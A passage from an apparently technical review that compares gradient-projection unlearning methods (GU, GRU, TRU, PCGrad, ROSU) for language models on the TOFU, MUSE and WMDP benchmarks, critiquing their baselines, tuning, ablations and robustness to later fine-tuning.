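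The WMDP results are similar. WGA with GU scored 38.2% on cybersecurity and 55.0% on MMLU. UNDIAL, an existing method with no projection, scored 38.3% and 56.0%, so it kept slightly more general knowledge at almost the same level of forgetting. GU greatly improved a badly damaged WGA run, but the result was no better than UNDIAL's.

To compare two methods fairly, an experimenter can run each at several settings, plot retention against forgetting, and compare retention at the same level of forgetting. If the goal is to imitate retraining, the best level to use is the retrained model's. Comparing forgetting at the same level of retention works equally well.

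On TOFU, with gradient difference at 5% and 10%, forget scores were identical with and without GU on all three models, and retention was higher with GU every time, by between 0.01 and 0.17. This is good evidence for GU, but the forget scores were all about 0.033, the lowest value that these runs reached. Extraction strength can't distinguish between two models that both reproduce almost nothing, so one of them may still hold more of the forgotten knowledge.

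When a run with projection is better on both forgetting and retention, as with SimNPO on TOFU, weaker forgetting can't explain the better retention. A better-tuned baseline could still match it.

### GRU on TOFU

Wang and colleagues tested GRU, which projects only when the forget and retain gradients conflict, on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. They report the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality; judging by their values, this is the natural logarithm. On this scale, a perfect match with retraining scores 0, and the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes −3.0. Each cell gives the score without GRU, then the score with it.

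| Method | Llama 2, 10%: forget quality | Llama 2, 10%: utility | Phi-1.5, 5%: forget quality | Phi-1.5, 5%: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −48.6 | 0.63 | −28.8 | 0.52 |
| Gradient ascent | −14.4 → −12.2 | 0.00 → 0.31 | −28.1 → −5.1 | 0.00 → 0.36 |
| Gradient difference | −13.9 → −11.8 | 0.39 → 0.54 | −6.6 → −5.8 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| NPO | −8.7 → −2.5 | 0.29 → 0.46 | −11.9 → −0.9 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
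| NPO with a retain term | −12.6 → −2.9 | 0.48 → 0.50 | −12.4 → −9.5 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| SimNPO with a retain term | −9.8 → −9.4 | 0.55 → 0.62 | −12.9 → −12.9 | 0.44 → 0.49 |

The full results cover seven forgetting methods, two models and two forget-set sizes, for a total of 28 comparisons. Adding GRU raised utility in all of them. It improved forget quality in 25 and left it unchanged in three. Six runs with GRU reached the threshold for meaningful forgetting, compared with none without it.

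These results are more consistent than GU's, partly because forget quality measures something different from extraction strength. Forget quality compares the model with a retrained one, so a collapsed model scores badly even if it has lost all the target knowledge. Anything that prevents collapse, including a lower learning rate, can therefore raise both utility and forget quality.

To deal with this problem, Wang and colleagues also compared unlearned models at matched utility. They took a weighted average of each unlearned model's weights and the original model's, choosing the weighting that kept 85%, 90% or 95% of the original utility, and then compared forget quality. The table gives the results for Phi-1.5 at 95% and 85%.

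| Method and utility kept | 5% forgotten, without → with GRU | 10% forgotten, without → with GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 85% | −22.0 → −8.6 | −35.3 → −20.8 |
| Gradient ascent, 95% | −28.1 → −18.8 | −39.8 → −33.9 |
| NPO, 85% | −15.7 → −9.5 | −31.9 → −15.2 |
| NPO, 95% | −25.0 → −14.0 | −38.2 → −20.8 |

GRU was better in all twelve comparisons, including those at 90%. This is stronger evidence for projection than the main results because retention was equal. But every model remained far from the threshold of −3.0, so none resembled a retrained model. The test also covers only Phi-1.5 and TOFU, and it relies on model utility, which can hide damage to the retained authors.

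### What GRU's ablations separate

GRU also clips the adjusted gradient to limit its length. To check whether clipping caused the gains, Wang and colleagues tested it without projection on Llama 2 at 5%. Gradient ascent with clipping still had zero utility and a forget quality of −20.8, compared with 0.51 and −3.2 with GRU. Clipping left NPO almost unchanged, with a utility of 0.50, while GRU raised its utility to 0.54.

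The control probably used a very loose clipping limit, because its GRU scores match those for a limit of 100, the loosest in a separate sensitivity test. Many of the Phi-1.5 runs used limits of 0.01 or 0.001. A tight limit can act like a lower learning rate, even under Adam. A gradient of length 0.001, spread evenly over seven billion weights, is about 10⁻⁸ per weight, close to the usual value of Adam's constant ε, which then shrinks the step. With a limit of 0.001 on Llama 2, gradient ascent with GRU left utility at 0.63 and forget quality at −29.7, close to the original model's 0.63 and −32.1. The control therefore rules out loose clipping as an explanation for the Llama 2 gains at 5%, but tight clipping could still explain the Phi-1.5 gains.

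The running average of retain gradients didn't help in the Llama 2 ablation. With NPO, giving the latest batch a weight of 0.01 in the average produced a utility of 0.47 and a forget quality of −11.9, compared with 0.57 and −9.0 using only the latest batch. Utility followed a similar pattern with gradient ascent. Including older gradients seems to have reduced accuracy more than averaging improved it by reducing noise.

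With gradient difference, GRU gave exactly the same results as no GRU when the latest batch had a high weight in the gradient average. The retain term in the objective had presumably already removed the conflict, so GRU had nothing to remove. GRU's small gain in the main results came from a run with a weight of only 0.05, where the average included many older gradients.

Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid using retain data. Their method, TRU, trains the original model further on a small batch of the forget set and records the change in the weights, called a task vector. It projects this vector against the gradient of the rest of the forget set, which stands in for retain data, and scales the result to length one. After doing this for every batch, it subtracts the average of these vectors from the original weights.

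The choice of stand-in is odd, because the method should forget those examples too. The published formulas also can't be quite right, because the constraint has the wrong sign and the correction adds a multiple of the task vector, which rescaling would cancel.

TRU nevertheless did better than the other methods that use no retain data. On Llama 2 at 10%, its forget quality was −4.9 and its utility was 0.47, compared with −8.7 and 0.29 for NPO. Subtracting a plain task vector reduced utility to zero.

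### GRU on MUSE and WMDP

Retention remained poor on MUSE. A model retrained without the forget set scored 30 on questions about that set and 69 on questions about retained knowledge. Every unlearned model scored zero on the forget questions, so all of them had forgotten more than retraining would remove. Projection prevented some of the damage to retained knowledge. The best run with GRU, which used NPO and a retain term, scored 31 on the retained questions, against 24 without GRU. Gradient ascent with GRU scored only 7. All of these models still lost more than half of their retained knowledge.

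On WMDP, GRU raised NPO's MMLU score from 30% to 37%, while biology accuracy fell from 26.6% to 25.6%. When NPO included a retain term, GRU raised MMLU from 47% to 50%, while biology accuracy fell from 27.1% to 26.4% and cybersecurity accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.2%. These gains in MMLU are useful because forgetting was almost unchanged, but both scores are still well below the original 58%.

### PCGrad and ROSU

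*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* compares PCGrad and ROSU with other methods on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The paper's aggregate score is the harmonic mean of three scores, for privacy, utility and removal of memorized answers.

| Method | Removal | Utility | Privacy | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Trained on retained data only | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
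| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PCGrad | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| UAM | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ROSU | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

PCGrad's removal score was 0.98, far above the target of 0.35 set by a model trained only on the retained data, and its privacy score was close to zero. Gradient difference, which doesn't use projection, had a similar removal score and kept more utility. Resolving conflicts between gradients at each step doesn't limit the total amount of forgetting.

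ROSU had higher privacy and utility than UAM at the same removal score. SimNPO removed almost as much as ROSU, and its utility was much higher, at 0.99 against 0.82. ROSU's aggregate score is therefore higher than SimNPO's almost entirely because of privacy.

The settings were chosen using only removal and utility. Of the seven perturbation radii tested for ROSU, the selected one gave the lowest privacy score, and the other six scored between 0.82 and 1.00. All seven gave an aggregate between 0.56 and 0.60, so ROSU's lead over RMU doesn't depend on the choice of radius.

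In ablations on language models, both parts of ROSU's update again mattered. Using only the projected forgetting step damaged retention. The retain correction alone removed no memorized answers on TOFU, and on WMDP it pushed general ability towards the level of random guessing. As in the image experiments, no test combined the same retain correction with an unprojected forgetting step.

On WMDP, a variant of ROSU that works on the model's internal representations lowered biology accuracy from 63.7% to 28.9% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 24.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.0%. UAM reached 29.3% on biology, 23.3% on cybersecurity and 56.4% on MMLU.

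The summary score on this benchmark adds the change in MMLU to the distances of the biology and cybersecurity scores from 25%. It was 0.054 for ROSU and 0.077 for UAM. More than half of this difference comes from UAM's cybersecurity accuracy being further below 25%, which doesn't suggest a failure to forget. ROSU's remaining advantage is about one percentage point, split between MMLU and biology.

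### Baselines and tuning

The three papers don't compare GU, GRU and ROSU on language models. Their WMDP results allow a rough comparison, since all three started from Zephyr-7B with almost the same scores. The GU runs targeted only cybersecurity knowledge, while the GRU and ROSU runs also targeted biology.

| Run | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference with GU | 23.8% | 49.4% |
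| NPO and a retain term, with GRU | 35.2% | 50.3% |
| RMU, in the GRU experiments | 31% | 41% |
| RMU with GRU | 28% | 44% |
| RMU, in the ROSU experiments | 27.6% | 56.6% |
| ROSU | 24.6% | 57.0% |

The two RMU baselines differ by almost 16 points on MMLU. Wang and colleagues set the weight of RMU's retain term to 100 instead of the default 1,200, citing instability. This change probably explains much of the gap. GRU improved this weak baseline by three points, but the result was still far below RMU alone in the ROSU experiments. A gain over a poorly tuned baseline may disappear when the baseline is tuned properly.

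GRU was also tuned more than the methods it modified. Wang and colleagues chose its two settings by grid search over 84 combinations, separately for different forgetting methods and benchmarks, but used the same learning rate for every method on a given model and benchmark. ROSU's radius, learning rate and forgetting strength were also selected together. Trying more combinations makes a good result more likely, so a fair test would give every baseline the same number of trials.

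Zhou and colleagues explain why they left earlier projection methods out of their language-model experiments:

- PGU and UNSC rely on statistics for each class, and text has no fixed set of classes.
- FG-OrIU and SEMU, a method that confines updates to a few directions derived from the forget set, need repeated matrix decompositions that are too expensive at this scale.
- OrthoGrad needs a separate gradient for every retained example.
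- UNO and MinNorm-OG have different objectives.

The reasons are plausible for most of these methods, though OrthoGrad with low-rank adapters would need far fewer computing resources than the full version. None of the reasons applies to GRU or PCGrad. Both need only an average retain gradient, and other researchers have run them on language models. GRU would have been the most useful baseline, because comparing it with GU would show whether using a basis of several directions and the optimizer's geometry improves on a single projection.

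The ROSU paper tested a simplified version of GU, and only on images, so its results are little evidence about how the full method performs on text. Like the other experiments here, the test was run by researchers with a competing method.

### Later fine-tuning

Developers often continue to train a model after unlearning, and anyone who has the weights can do so. The experiments on GU and GRU end when unlearning ends, so they don't show whether further training would bring back the forgotten knowledge.

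Projected forgetting may survive ordinary fine-tuning better than unprojected forgetting. Training on retained data quickly reverses movement along directions where the retain loss curves steeply but hardly affects movement along flat ones, so forgetting along flat directions should last longer. Projection helps here only if it keeps the update out of the steep directions, and projecting out a single loss gradient often fails to do this.

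This argument doesn't apply when someone trains the model on the forgotten material itself. The gradient of the training loss can then also point back along the flat directions, and projection during unlearning doesn't block it.

Yan and colleagues retrained their PRISM models on forget data. After 50 steps, the version with projection had kept far more retained knowledge than the version without it. However, their scores don't measure how quickly the models relearned the forgotten passages.

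A direct test would start from models unlearned with and without projection that have forgotten equally. It would train copies of each on retained data, on unrelated text and on a few forgotten examples, and measure extraction strength on the rest of the forget set as training proceeds. It would also need a model retrained without the forget set as a control. Any model can learn new examples, so the results would suggest that the old knowledge was still in the weights only if extraction strength rose faster than in the control.
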